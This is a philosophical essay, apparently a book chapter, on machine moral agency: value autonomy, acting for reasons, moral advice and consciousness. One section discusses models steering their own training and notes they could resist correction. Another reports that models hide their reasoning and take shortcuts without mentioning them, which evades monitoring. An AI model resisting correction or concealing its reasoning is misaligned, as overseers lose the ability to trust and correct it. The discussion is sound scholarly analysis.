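5. Humans and artificial agents therefore differ in kind, and not just in degree.

Fossa says that humans have a *direct* relation to values and artificial agents a *mediated* one. If the relief robot puts lives before property, it acts on a value that someone else chose. The coordinator may hold the same value and may also have learned it from someone else, but can ask whether it is right. Fossa prefers this way of separating Moor's full agents from explicit ones because he doubts that appeals to consciousness, intentionality and free will can settle the matter.

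The second step is about what people want machines for, which doesn't show what machines could do. A family might get a dog only to guard the house and find that it has become attached to the children. So the argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which Fossa supports partly by describing the choice of values as external to a machine's moral functioning "by definition". If somebody built a machine that did choose its values, he could reply that it wasn't the kind of thing he meant. That is reasonable in an account of tools, but it doesn't show whether such a machine is possible.

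### Autonomy and heteronomy

Engineers call a system autonomous if it can do its job without constant supervision. Philosophers influenced by Kant call a person autonomous if she governs herself by principles she has examined and accepted. A delivery drone is autonomous in the engineers' sense because it finds its own route, but it does not choose what it delivers. Fossa thinks that using one word for both leads people to assume that a machine that needs no supervision also governs itself morally.

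The opposite term, *heteronomy*, means being governed by values taken from elsewhere without examination, and it seems to fit machines much better. Fossa has a reservation about this word too. It is a criticism when applied to a person, and no person can be fully heteronomous. A soldier who carries out an order has to understand it, work out what it requires on the spot, and go along with it when he could have refused. He has used the judgement he claims to have handed over, which is why "I was only following orders" is a poor excuse.

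According to Fossa, a machine's obedience involves no such choice. He therefore calls artificial agents the first real case of full heteronomy, but uses the term without blame. On this view, people who worry about robots with the mentality of a bureaucrat or a psychopath are making a category mistake, because those are ways for a human to go wrong. Fossa thinks people should want machines to conform uncritically to given values, even though such conformity is alarming in a person.

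Fossa's account of orders also creates a problem for him. He takes it from the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that the real meaning of an order is settled only when somebody carries it out in a particular situation. Suppose the relief robot has to put lives before property and finds a farmer who won't leave without his cattle. Towing the cattle might count as saving property or as the only way to save the farmer. Whatever the robot does, it makes the value more definite than people had left it. People could review and overrule the decision, but if the robot makes a thousand such decisions in a night, nobody will review most of them. Serving a broad value therefore involves a little of what Fossa reserves for humans.

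### Regularities and norms

Fossa argues that a learning system's relation to values is still mediated by people, even though nobody writes its values down. The system extracts statistical regularities from data, and finding a regularity is not the same as endorsing a norm. He imagines a system that learns to advise a bank on mortgages and turns out to discriminate by skin colour. The bank would go back and check the data, and it would be absurd for it to treat the result as new evidence against the norm of non-discrimination. The system's output counts as a value only if people accept it as one, so learning changes only how the value is put in.

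This is right about the mortgage system, but people treat children in much the same way. If a child in a prejudiced town concludes that some of her neighbours deserve less, a good teacher corrects her rather than reconsidering equality. Correcting a learner's values therefore can't show that the learner will never have values of its own. The difference comes later, when the child has grown up and accuses the teacher of being unfair, and the teacher has to consider whether that is true.

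Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, makes a similar complaint about both of the main ways to build moral machines. In a rule-based machine, somebody has to decide in advance which principle takes priority. Richter discusses a program that reasons about self-driving car crashes and can change its recommendation when it receives further evidence, such as the existence of a duty. Its programmers had already decided that duties would override consequences, so the program doesn't weigh one against the other, though it appears to, and it can't discuss why duties should take priority.

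A machine that learns can't question the norm it is being optimised for. In another of Richter's examples, a robot has to fetch milk by the fastest route while attending to crying babies on the way. It learned to help the babies from records of what people had done, and it outperformed people at the combined task. But it only reinforced behaviour already in the data, without considering what the behaviour was for. Richter also describes an experiment on the pronouns that language models use for people in different occupations. The researchers could steer a model towards using "he" and "she" equally, or towards matching the share of women in each job in US statistics. The method worked for both targets but provided no way to decide which was better.

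Richter is clearly right about the training process. An algorithm that adjusts a model to score higher on some measure doesn't evaluate whether the measure is a good one. That doesn't mean the finished model can't. Evolution shaped human brains without evaluating what it selected for, and humans now criticise the results. If somebody asks a current language model whether the pronouns it uses should reflect equality or the labour market, it can argue for either and point out what is wrong with both.

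Richter seems to accept some of this. Richter holds that people justify and criticise norms by giving each other reasons within shared social practices, and that language models look like possible participants. But Richter thinks we lack an adequate account of what moral competence is, and therefore of how to tell whether a model has it.

### Kant's free and rational agent

In 2009, Ryan Tonkens challenged anyone who wants to build a Kantian moral agent. As White explains in *Autonomous Reboot*, such an agent has to be both rational and free, but machine ethicists also want it to be perfectly ethical and not merely reliable. These requirements are in tension. For Kant, a moral agent imposes the moral law on itself, and a human agent can also fail to follow it. If engineers make it impossible for the machine to act wrongly, it is hard to see how it is free in the relevant sense, but they can't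 guarantee how it will behave if they leave it free.

It is also unclear whether anyone should build a Kantian machine. Kant held that people must never treat a free and rational being merely as a means, and people usually build machines to use them. Tonkens concluded that creating Kantian machines would be anti-Kantian. He thought this should worry the whole field, because a moral framework for machines should at least permit the machines that follow it to exist.

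White disagrees, arguing that an engineer can create such an agent without breaking Kant's rule. The comparison with parents supports this. A couple may have a child partly because they want help on the farm, and they wrong the child only if they treat it as nothing more than help. The demand for perfection also looks optional, since nobody expects a human coordinator to be perfect.

This challenge doesn't affect programs such as Singh's or Olson's, which only run Kant's test on other people's maxims. They aren't free or rational in Kant's sense, and using them doesn't wrong them. The challenge is a serious problem for people who want a machine to choose its own values and also want a guarantee that it will choose the right ones, even if they don't accept Kant's ethics.

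### Breaking ties

Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, propose a more specific ability that they think humans have and current AI lacks. They take it from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who imagines a person choosing between becoming a philosopher and becoming a trapeze artist. She has carefully weighed all the reasons, and they favour neither career. She could toss a coin, which seems a poor way to choose a life, or keep going over the reasons, perhaps forever. Or she could take something she cares about, such as a secret love of sequins, and *make* it her reason for choosing the trapeze. Chang calls this a voluntarist reason. Its force comes from the person's own commitment, and she partly determines who she is by making such commitments.

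Swanepoel and Corks compare this with how AI systems break ties. Their main example is a group of neural networks that vote on whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. If the vote is tied, the system can:

- choose whichever animal was more common in the training data
- add up how confident each network was, or look for the most similar photograph it already knows
- follow the network that comes first in the program's numbering
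- pick at random.

None of these involves committing to anything, so Swanepoel and Corks conclude that current AI fails at this part of agency.

The comparison is strange because what a photograph shows doesn't depend on anyone's commitment. A tied vote means that the system has failed to identify the answer, whereas in Chang's case the reasons don't settle the answer. A language model would have been a fairer test. Asked to choose between the two careers, it can easily write that it picks the trapeze because of the sequins, but writing this may not amount to a commitment. One sign of commitment would be that the same concern guides its later choices, but a model that starts each conversation afresh may pick philosophy an hour later.

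It is also doubtful that a moral agent should use this ability very often. Swanepoel and Corks describe a manager with two equally good applicants who makes one applicant's membership of a debating club her reason to hire that person. If debating is relevant to the job, the applicants weren't tied. If it isn't, the other applicant has a fair complaint, and a coin toss would have treated them both better. The same is true of the coordinator who has one boat and two groups in exactly equal danger. Winfield's dithering robot didn't need a reason of its own either, only a rule for sticking with one stand-in.

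Created reasons do seem to matter in deciding what kind of life to lead, or what to stand for when several answers are defensible. That is close to what Fossa means by determining values, so the argument may point to a real gap, though one with little bearing on who should get the boat.

### Upbringing and design

The most natural reply to Fossa is that people don't choose their values from scratch either. They get them from parents, teachers and neighbours, and mostly keep them. If a person's values can still be her own, it isn't obvious why a machine's origins should prevent its values from being its own.

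Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued that design is different because it resembles manipulation. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) examines this through a series of thought experiments. In one by Alfred Mele, Ann is a philosopher who works hard and loves it. Her colleague Beth has other interests. After failing to persuade Beth to work harder, a dean has scientists rework her psychology until it matches Ann's. Beth now works just as hard and, on reflection, fully approves of doing so. Many people feel that Ann governs herself and Beth doesn't. Since the two now have the same values and endorse them in the same way, the difference must lie in their histories.

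In another of Mele's cases, Diana, who can predict the future, assembles a zygote atom by atom so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later. Ernie is much more like a designed robot than Beth is, because Diana didn't override an earlier Ernie. John Martin Fischer thinks that a manipulated adult isn't responsible but that somebody like Ernie can be, because nobody replaced his way of reasoning with another. Harry Frankfurt went further and held that responsibility depends only on what a person is like now, however he came to be that way.

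Gudmunsen disagrees with both and defends a condition on autonomy called Agentless Sources, under which an agent does not act autonomously if another agent's action is the causal source of what it does. The causal source is the earlier factor that the action depends on most reliably across different circumstances. If a woman goes home after a friend suggests it, the suggestion may be one cause, but if she would have gone anyway, the source is her own decision.

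On this account, ordinary upbringing usually leaves autonomy intact. Parents influence their children a great deal, but their influence competes with genes, friends, luck, evolved desires and the child's own reasoning. Other people may be the source of a few of an adult's habits, but seldom of most of what she does. Gudmunsen accepts that a child indoctrinated by a cult from birth may be an exception. A designed machine has no evolved desires to compete with its designers' plans. Designers also adapt their plans to circumstances. Someone designing a golf ball for the moon would use a heavier material to get the same result, so the result depends more reliably on the designer's purpose than on the conditions. Gudmunsen concludes that design normally undermines autonomy, including in every current system produced by ordinary machine learning. The most promising exception would be artificial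 agents that evolve, if their designers leave enough of the outcome to evolution.

It is less clear how this applies to a language model. Much of what it has absorbed about honesty or cruelty comes from text by millions of people, and no single one of them is the source of anything it does. But if a model turned out callous, its developers would notice and retrain it, and they could keep correcting it until they got what they wanted, as with the golf ball. Parents also correct their children, but children argue back and eventually move out. I think this is the most convincing difference between upbringing and design, and it concerns who keeps control more than where the values came from.

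Agentless Sources awkwardly implies that Beth would be autonomous if she had acquired Ann's psychology by walking through a freak electrical field, with no dean or scientists involved. Gudmunsen accepts this, although this Beth is identical to the one the scientists changed. That may be the right result for deciding whom to blame, since only one of the cases has somebody else to hold responsible. But it is an odd answer to whether the values are hers. Both Beths could reconsider their devotion to work tomorrow, and to decide whether the values are theirs, it would be natural to look at whether they can do that and whether anything would change if they did.

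But this doesn't fully answer the worry about history, because the scientists also changed which values Beth tends to endorse. If she reconsiders her new life and approves of it, she is judging it by standards they gave her.

### A constitution for Claude

That worry applies directly to current models. In early work on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's researchers replaced some human feedback with feedback from another model that followed written principles. One version used specific principles against traits such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, while another used only the general principle of doing what is best for humanity. Richter objected that the specific traits were more psychological than moral, and that the work lacked a framework, such as virtue ethics, to explain what a good character would be.

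In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its model Claude, which partly answers this objection. It describes the character and values the company hopes Claude will have, and usually gives reasons for them. Anthropic uses the document in training, invites disagreement with it, and has asked Claude models for comments on it. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, quotes the constitution's statement that it "is likely to change in important ways in the future."

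Claude can read the constitution, find two passages that conflict, think of a case where following it would be wrong, and suggest an amendment. No earlier machine discussed here could do anything comparable. MedEthEx couldn't read its four conditions, let alone object to the first one. Philosophers do something similar when they seek what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles to fit considered judgements about cases and the judgements to fit the principles. In an example from Richter, a utilitarian might support saving a health service money by cutting expensive treatment for elderly people. Somebody objects that this fails to respect people equally whatever their age, and the utilitarian then has to change the principle or explain why it shouldn't change. A language model can produce every step of that exchange.

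So machines now seem able to examine values as well as conform to them, at least if examining values means producing relevant criticism. This still differs in three ways from what a person does when she changes her mind.

The criticism has no lasting effect on Claude by itself. A person who becomes convinced that she has been treating her employees unfairly is slightly changed by it. But a conversation with Claude doesn't change the model's weights, so the next conversation starts from the same place unless Claude has some form of stored memory.

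Claude's approval of the constitution is also weak evidence that the constitution is good, for the same reason that Beth's approval of her new life is weak evidence that her new life is good. Training a model on a document is likely to make the model think well of it. The model's objections are more informative, especially where they go against what the training encouraged.

Anthropic decides what to do about the objections. People who grow up under a country's constitution can come to dislike it and vote to change it, whereas Claude can only comment. Fossa could fairly say that the relation is still mediated, because people approve the values in the end. But this results from an arrangement that Anthropic could change, so it doesn't establish the difference of principle between humans and machines that Fossa set out to show.

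### Protecting goals during training

A model might also influence its own values through how it behaves in training. The LessWrong essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* mentions evidence that models sometimes change their behavior because of its effect on later versions, and sometimes describe those versions as their future selves.

Developers reward some of a model's actions in training, which makes those actions more likely in later versions. A model given this information can take it into account. Suppose a model could earn a reward by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. It might reason that taking the reward would teach later versions to cheat, that its developers wouldn't want this, and that it should solve the problem properly.

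On one reading, this model is still serving its developers' goals, or what it treats as their goals, only more thoroughly than usual. A gardener who fixes a fence before the owner notices it is broken is likewise still working on the owner's garden.

On the other reading, the model has started to do something that Fossa reserves for people. Developers give a model its values through training, and a system that only conformed would change in whatever direction the rewards pushed it. The model in the example distinguishes what the training rewards from what the developers really want, and chooses the latter. To do that, it has to form its own view of which values should survive, and act on it. The same reasoning could preserve bad goals, because a model that is wrong about what its developers want would resist correction for the same reason.

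The first reading fits the coding example better, because the model appeals to what its developers want and not to its own opinion of what is good. The difference between protecting a value and questioning it also seems relevant. Someone who guards her parents' beliefs against every outside influence may have thought about them less than someone who lets them change. But even on this reading, the developers lose some control over the result, and their control was the main difference between design and upbringing.

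The LessWrong essay also distinguishes between being able to explain an action's consequences and letting them affect the choice. A model that can describe how training works may still ignore that knowledge when it acts, so a good answer to a question about training wouldn't show that the model protects any goal. Forethought argues that the behaviour developers aim for now will strongly influence later, more powerful models. If so, goals that a model protects today could last for some time.

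An experiment could help decide between the readings. Researchers could tell a model, credibly and early in training, that its developers had changed their minds about some goal. If the model was only serving the developers, it should stop protecting the old goal. If it kept protecting that goal and argued that the developers had been right the first time, the goal would be much harder to describe as theirs.

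## Acting for moral reasons and speaking with moral authority

A model that writes honest code when it could cheat might do so to protect its developers' goals, because it expects a reward, or because cheating is wrong. The code would look the same in all three cases, which is why acting for moral reasons is a separate item on the relief coordinator's list.

Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everybody the same price, even a child who wouldn't notice being overcharged, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. In Kant's terms, the shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not from duty. More generally, a person acts *in accordance with* a reason if she does what it favours, and acts *for* that reason only if it explains why she did it.

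The difference can show when circumstances change. If a customer is about to leave town for good and nobody is watching, the shopkeeper has no business reason to be honest, but someone who charges fair prices because overcharging is unfair still has the same reason as before. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. It avoids bumping into people, which is morally good, but it does so only because it avoids bumping into anything.

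Acting from duty does not obviously require feelings. In a joint paper with Poulsen and colleagues, Erica Neely pointed out that Kantian ethics is supposed to apply to all rational beings and depends only on rationality. She thought an AI could be a Kantian ethical agent whether or not it could feel. Anyone who thinks machines can't act for moral reasons therefore has to explain what they lack besides feelings.

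### Soldiers with the wrong motives

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered an explanation in an argument against autonomous weapons. They supposed, for the sake of argument, that such a weapon could make decisions as good as a human soldier's, and argued that deploying it would still be wrong. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, describes the two cases they relied on. One soldier fights in a just war and obeys all its rules, but kills because he hates the enemy's race. Another also follows the rules, but killing people means nothing to him. The argument then goes roughly like this:

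1. It is wrong to deploy either soldier, because he doesn't kill for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon can't act for the right reasons, because it can't act for any reasons at all.
3. So it is wrong to deploy the weapon, even if it always chooses the right target.

The second step depends on a view about what reasons are. On the standard account, Donald Davidson's, somebody acts for a reason when a belief and a desire together cause the act in the right way. For example, a medic runs towards a wounded man because she wants to save him and believes he is still alive. Purves and colleagues denied that machines have beliefs or desires. They also thought machines couldn't see something as counting in favour of an act, which other accounts require.

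The first step is less secure than it looks. The racist soldier is objectionable because of his hatred, and a machine without reasons has none. Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, suggests that a weapon that can't act for bad reasons might be preferable to ordinary soldiers, who can. The indifferent soldier is a closer comparison, but he presumably has non-moral reasons, such as his pay or the threat of a court martial. Readers may also find him disturbing because they suspect he would behave badly if nobody were watching, although the example rules that out.

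Motives also have to be weighed against results. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) compares a human soldier with sound moral judgement, who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, with a machine that has no moral reasons and picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, the soldier would hit 15 more wrong targets than the machine. It is hard to believe that the people living nearby should prefer the soldier. Purves and colleagues accepted that their objection could be outweighed if the machines were much better, so they weren't arguing for an absolute ban.

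That concession weakens a counterargument by Madock, who imagines countries agreeing to settle wars using only robots, in an area without civilians. Madock argues that such a war must be permissible because nobody would die, but that Purves and colleagues would have to call it impermissible. They could reply that their objection is outweighed here, or that it doesn't apply because robots destroying other robots aren't deciding whether anybody lives.

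### A state that does the work of a reason

Whether a machine can act for reasons depends on the second step, and is a separate question from whether it is right to deploy a weapon. Madock says in a footnote that this step is, strictly speaking, incorrect, because machines do have reasons for their decisions, although these may be hard to discover and unlike human ones. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several recent philosophers who think AI systems may have beliefs and desires, or something close to them. For example, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argued in 2024 that AI systems may meet key conditions in leading accounts of internal representation and dispositions to act.

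One can defend this view by arguing that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of its causal role. Suppose the relief robot stores the information that the nursing home's generator is failing. It got this information from a radio report, would delete it if somebody reported a repair, and sends the boat because of it and its goal of saving lives. On this account, the stored information explains the robot's action as fully as the coordinator's belief explains her decision, so the robot acts for a reason.

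Patrick Butlin thinks that some machines can act for reasons even without beliefs or desires. Semler explains that Butlin has in mind a kind of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Some of these systems also learn the likely results of each action and use them to plan several steps ahead. Such a system might clear a blocked road, which earns no reward in itself, because the clear road makes three rescues possible. For Butlin, the system's reason for clearing the road is that doing so leads to the rescues.

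Semler replies that this wouldn't make them *moral* reasons. ChatGPT's developers had people rank possible answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and then trained the chatbot to produce answers that would rank highly. Semler argues that if the chatbot avoids a sexist answer, it does so because people would rank that answer low. If they had preferred sexist answers, it would have given those. So the chatbot resembles Kant's shopkeeper, with high rankings in place of a good reputation.

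Semler's description of the training is fair, but the finished chatbot may work differently. Suppose the shopkeeper teaches his daughter to be honest because it is good for business. She may stay honest after she leaves the shop, when honesty no longer brings in customers. She would have learned to cheat from a different father, but that doesn't show she is honest for the sake of profit. Researchers could test what a chatbot responds to by giving it cases where the pleasing answer differs from the right one. If a man asks it to agree that his sister deserves no help, and it always agrees, that would support Semler's description.

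Semler also sets a higher standard for responding to moral reasons. An agent must be sensitive to ethical considerations, recognise them *as* moral reasons, and be able to control its decisions accordingly. The requirement to recognise moral reasons as such may be too strict for people as well. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing he is doing wrong. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck still deserves moral credit because he responds to Jim's humanity, which is what makes the act right. If that is correct, a machine could act for a moral reason without classifying it as one, provided it responded to what makes the act right.

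A state with the right causal role therefore seems enough for acting for a reason, and it may be enough for acting for a moral reason if it tracks what makes the act right. Those who disagree usually say the agent must also understand why the reason matters. Purves and Jenkins, two of the original three critics, later took this view about weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they and Skerker hold that artificial agents can't understand the value of human life.

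### Asking for a justification

An obvious way to find out why a machine did something is to ask it. Moor thought the most credible test of a machine's ethical competence was probably to compare its justifications with those of good human decision-makers, because people often disagree about which verdict is right.

The shopkeeper could easily pass this test. Asked why he doesn't overcharge children, he would say that it would be unfair, which is an excellent justification but not his reason. Moor's test can reveal why a machine acts as it does only if the reasons the machine gives are the ones that produced its decision.

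The reasons a language model gives for an answer are often not what led it to that answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave two models sample questions where the right answer was always option (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong. Each explanation they wrote could look sensible by itself, but almost none mentioned the pattern.

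Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61%, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone reading only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that recent models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

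People misreport their reasons too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right more than three times as often as the one on the far left, and gave reasons such as the quality of the knit. When the researchers asked whether position had influenced them, almost all said no. Similarly, Turpin's models tended to choose (A), but their explanations cited other reasons.

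In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg reported on a questionnaire about moral principles that used a trick page to reverse the meaning of some statements after people had answered. About two-thirds of participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many then argued for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

People's explanations of their decisions can be unreliable too, so an unreliable explanation can't by itself show that a machine doesn't act for reasons, unless people don't either. But this unreliability does make Moor's test much weaker for both people and machines. A good justification shows that a decision *can* be justified, which helps somebody deciding whether to follow it. It doesn't help them predict what the machine will do in a later case where the justification and the process that actually produced the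 decision favor different actions.

Researchers can rerun a machine's decision with one fact changed, which they can't do with a person's. If the relief robot says it chose the nursing home because of the failing generator, they can give it the same night with a working generator. If the boat now goes to the family on the roof, the generator made a difference. If the boat still goes to the nursing home, the robot may have invented the reason, or it may have had two good reasons, either of which would have been enough. To find out which, the researchers would have to vary several facts together. A model that recognises the experiment may also behave differently in a real flood.

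### Adam's father

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that a machine would not be moral even if it had good reasons and reported them honestly. Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita and begins with three people who need help with a decision.

Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack left no instructions. He is a philosopher who spent his career arguing for doing what is best for the greatest number, though he often put his own family first. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do. He installs an app that accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps well that night.

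Brian uses an app to work out the payments on a mortgage. Charles follows an engineer's advice about his faulty car without thinking further.

Brian and Charles have behaved sensibly, but Adam's behaviour looks to Sparrow like a caricature of moral reasoning. It makes no difference who does Brian's calculation, as long as they are competent. But Adam's dilemma is his own, and if he later comes to think he chose wrongly, he will feel remorse for his own decision, and the quality of the app's advice will not comfort him. Sparrow claims that who Adam is, and how he thinks about his father, can be part of the dilemma. Thinking about it sentimentally, for instance, would itself be a way of getting it wrong, not just a possible cause of a mistake. Sparrow is not claiming that morality is a matter of opinion, since Adam can't make his choice right just by approving of it.

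Sparrow also argues that moral advice gets part of its force from the life of the person giving it. Anyone could explain a moral theory to Adam, and so could a book, but the most valuable advice usually comes from somebody who has faced a similar decision. A sentence that is profound when one person says it can be banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has not lived a life that could give its advice this force, and it has no face or voice from which others could tell whether it meant what it said, so it can't stand behind its words. Sparrow concludes that a machine can be neither wise nor foolish.

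The same reasoning applies to machines that act. Sparrow argues that their decisions aren't decisions *for them*, because nobody can make sense of a machine whose life is ruined by guilt or transformed by forgiveness. Any ethics in a weapon or a driverless car comes from its designers and users.

Adam seems to have done something wrong, but it isn't clear that the app is to blame. He failed to think about the decision, and he would have been just as shallow if he had telephoned the panel of ethicists, written down the majority verdict and gone to bed. If the app had instead prompted him to recall what Zack said when his own mother was dying, and Adam had spent the night remembering it, the decision would still have been his, and the app would have helped him take it seriously.

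The claim that machines can't be foolish is also doubtful. Delphi's answers about saving 100 and 101 people were foolish, and we can tell that without seeing a face. Sparrow could call them errors and keep the word "foolish" for people, but Adam would still have good reason to prefer a model that didn't make them.

### Decisions that shouldn't be personal

Adam's case favours Sparrow's argument because the patient is Adam's father. In triage, the personal element that matters so much in Adam's case would be a source of unfairness. Hospitals write triage protocols partly so that a patient's chances won't depend on who is on duty. If the coordinator's brother were on the roof, her colleagues would want someone else to decide where the boat goes, and she might want that too.

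Sparrow could reply that the decision is still hers in one respect. If the family drowns, she may lie awake over it for years, even if she followed the protocol and the protocol was right. A machine that made the same choice wouldn't. This seems true, but it concerns how the decision affects her afterwards, not how well she chose. Sparrow separates the two, saying that anyone could in theory make a practical decision with serious consequences for other people, but that moral responsibility for it stays with a particular person. Triage can be divided in the same way, with the robot working out where the boat should go and the person who put it in charge having to live with the result.

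Many of the decisions people want to automate, such as how to share out supplies, are more like triage than like Adam's choice. The claim that moral dilemmas belong to particular people is most convincing where a relationship is part of the problem, since a machine could know everything about Zack's medical condition without being his son.

### Advice from strangers

People also take moral advice from strangers whose faces they have never seen. A woman deciding whether to move her mother into a care home might read a newspaper letter from someone who did and regretted it. She can't check the writer's character or hear their tone of voice, but the letter may still change her mind. So an adviser doesn't need an expressive face or body for their advice to carry weight.

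The letter nevertheless carries weight with her partly because she believes the writer lived through what it describes. If she learned that a journalist had made it up, "I have regretted it every day" would lose nearly all its force. But if the letter also said that she should ask her mother before looking at any brochures, that would still be good advice, because she can think it over and judge it for herself without trusting anyone.

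Philosophers disagree about whether people should ever adopt a moral view purely on somebody else's word. In an example by Alison Hills, Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat, realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she accepts a friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Even if the friend is right and completely trustworthy, Eleanor doesn't understand why it is wrong, so she can't explain it to anyone else or work out whether the same reasons apply to eggs. Deferring to a chatbot has the same drawback, which the friend's experience of human life doesn't remove.

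A machine's advice is therefore stronger when listeners can assess the reasons for themselves than when they must rely on the machine's authority. The people in the Moral Turing Test who trusted GPT-4's passages more than a student's may have been responding to good arguments or imagining a thoughtful person behind the words.

A chatbot that tells Adam "I know how hard it is to lose a father" is claiming an experience it hasn't had. It could instead tell him what bereaved people have written about similar decisions, including those who changed their minds years later. The authority would then belong to those people, and Adam would rely on the chatbot only to report them accurately.

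## Consciousness, intentionality and free will

A chatbot can relay what bereaved people have written, but it has never grieved for anyone. Many philosophers think that a machine can't be a moral agent at all without consciousness, intentionality and free will, the features that Moor reserved for full ethical agents.

People who disagree about whether a machine can be a moral agent may disagree about the machine or about what "moral agent" means. If they would still disagree after learning every fact about how the machine works, their dispute is about the definition; otherwise it is about the machine.

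### Consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, distinguishes two things that philosophers call consciousness. *Phenomenal* consciousness is what an experience feels like, such as the hurt of a burn. *Access* consciousness is the availability of information to other mental processes, such as memory and reasoning. If the relief robot's planner can use the report about the failing generator, the robot has something like access consciousness of that report. Semler accepts that moral agents need access consciousness. The dispute is about whether they also need phenomenal consciousness.

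Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that they need to be conscious, because a moral agent has to deliberate and understand, and nothing can do either without consciousness. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, concentrates on understanding. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that matches a human being molecule for molecule and behaves in the same way but feels nothing. It cries at sad films without being sad. A moral zombie would give to charity, insult people and betray its friends as humans do, but without any empathy or guilt. Véliz thinks that algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some tasks, such as selecting job applicants. The argument goes roughly like this:

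1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons and doesn't merely behave in line with them.
2. A consideration is a reason for an agent only if the agent cares about it.
3. Something that can't feel can't care about anything.
4. So an algorithm that can't feel can't act for moral reasons, and isn't a moral agent.

Suppose a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. In Véliz's view, her aching arms only trigger an instruction in the robot. They aren't a reason for it to help, because it has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. For such a machine, values are at most items on a list, each with a number for its importance.

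Semler denies that wanting something has to involve feeling. In one example, Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard. She feels no longing for it, but the desire still explains why she looks for one. Véliz could answer that Thea's wants must eventually lead back to something she has feelings about. That may usually be true of people, but most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for the sake of their own feelings.

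Pain is a harder case, because Véliz holds that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain. Semler replies that people often understand things they haven't experienced. Somebody who has never lost a relative can still have the concept of grief. People don't always reach such understanding by extrapolating from their own experience, since a person with depression could fairly object to a friend who claimed to understand it from having been sad. And if a man said he couldn't see what was wrong with how his firm treated women because he had never been one, that would be a poor excuse.

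But all these people have felt something, and a machine may have no feelings to start from. Moor suggested giving robots a database of human needs and the signs that reveal them, so that they could infer what they can't feel. A robot might learn that a man who sits silently on a roof can be in more trouble than one who is shouting. It could also learn that pain disturbs sleep and that people will give up a great deal to stop it. It is hard to name a moral conclusion that such a robot still couldn't reach. Moor conceded that robots without empathy would sometimes overlook what people need, but researchers can measure how often that happens.

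Research on people with unusual forms of empathy doesn't settle whether moral agency requires feeling. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola distinguishes working out what somebody feels from sharing the feeling. Psychopaths tend to be good at the first and poor at the second, while autistic people tend to be the other way round. Aaltola infers that moral agency depends on sharing feelings. Semler answers that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents, and that they have other problems governing themselves. Everyone in these studies is conscious, so the studies don't show what a being that felt nothing could do.

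Véliz and Semler disagree about whether a moral zombie, which behaves just as a person does but feels nothing, would be a moral agent. Véliz concludes that Moor's explicit and full agents are a single category, because nothing can identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them without sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. But a zombie would by definition respond just as a person does, so "adequately" must mean more than giving the right response. Semler accepts that zombies would be moral agents. No discovery could show which of them is right, because everything about how zombies behave and what they feel is already specified in the thought experiment.

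Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended a much more permissive view in 2004, which they called "mind-less morality". They proposed three criteria for being an agent:

- *Interactivity*: the agent and its environment act on each other.
- *Autonomy*: the agent can change its own state without an outside stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: experience can change the rules by which the agent changes its state.

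On their account, an agent that meets these criteria and can cause moral good or harm is a moral agent, even if it has no mind. Véliz objects that tornadoes also operate without human help. A tornado may be autonomous in this sense, but it doesn't learn, so it isn't adaptable. A spam filter is a better counterexample because it reads incoming mail, updates itself overnight, changes its rules as users correct it, and can do harm by hiding an email sent by a hospital.

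Floridi and Sanders could accept that the filter is a moral agent, because they separated being the source of a harm from being responsible for it. Semler calls such definitions revisionary, which seems fair. The definitions are useful for working out what to repair or switch off, but most people want to know something else when they ask whether a machine is a moral agent.

Moor argued against requiring consciousness by comparing ethics to chess. A chess program isn't conscious, but it plays well because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well. Moor saw no reason why ethics should need more. However, a player's motive doesn't affect how good a chess move is, while many people think the motive behind a kind act matters a great deal. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a machine without consciousness could work out what to do, which is all an explicit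 agent has to do, but it doesn't show that such a machine would be a full ethical agent.

### A condition that nobody can test

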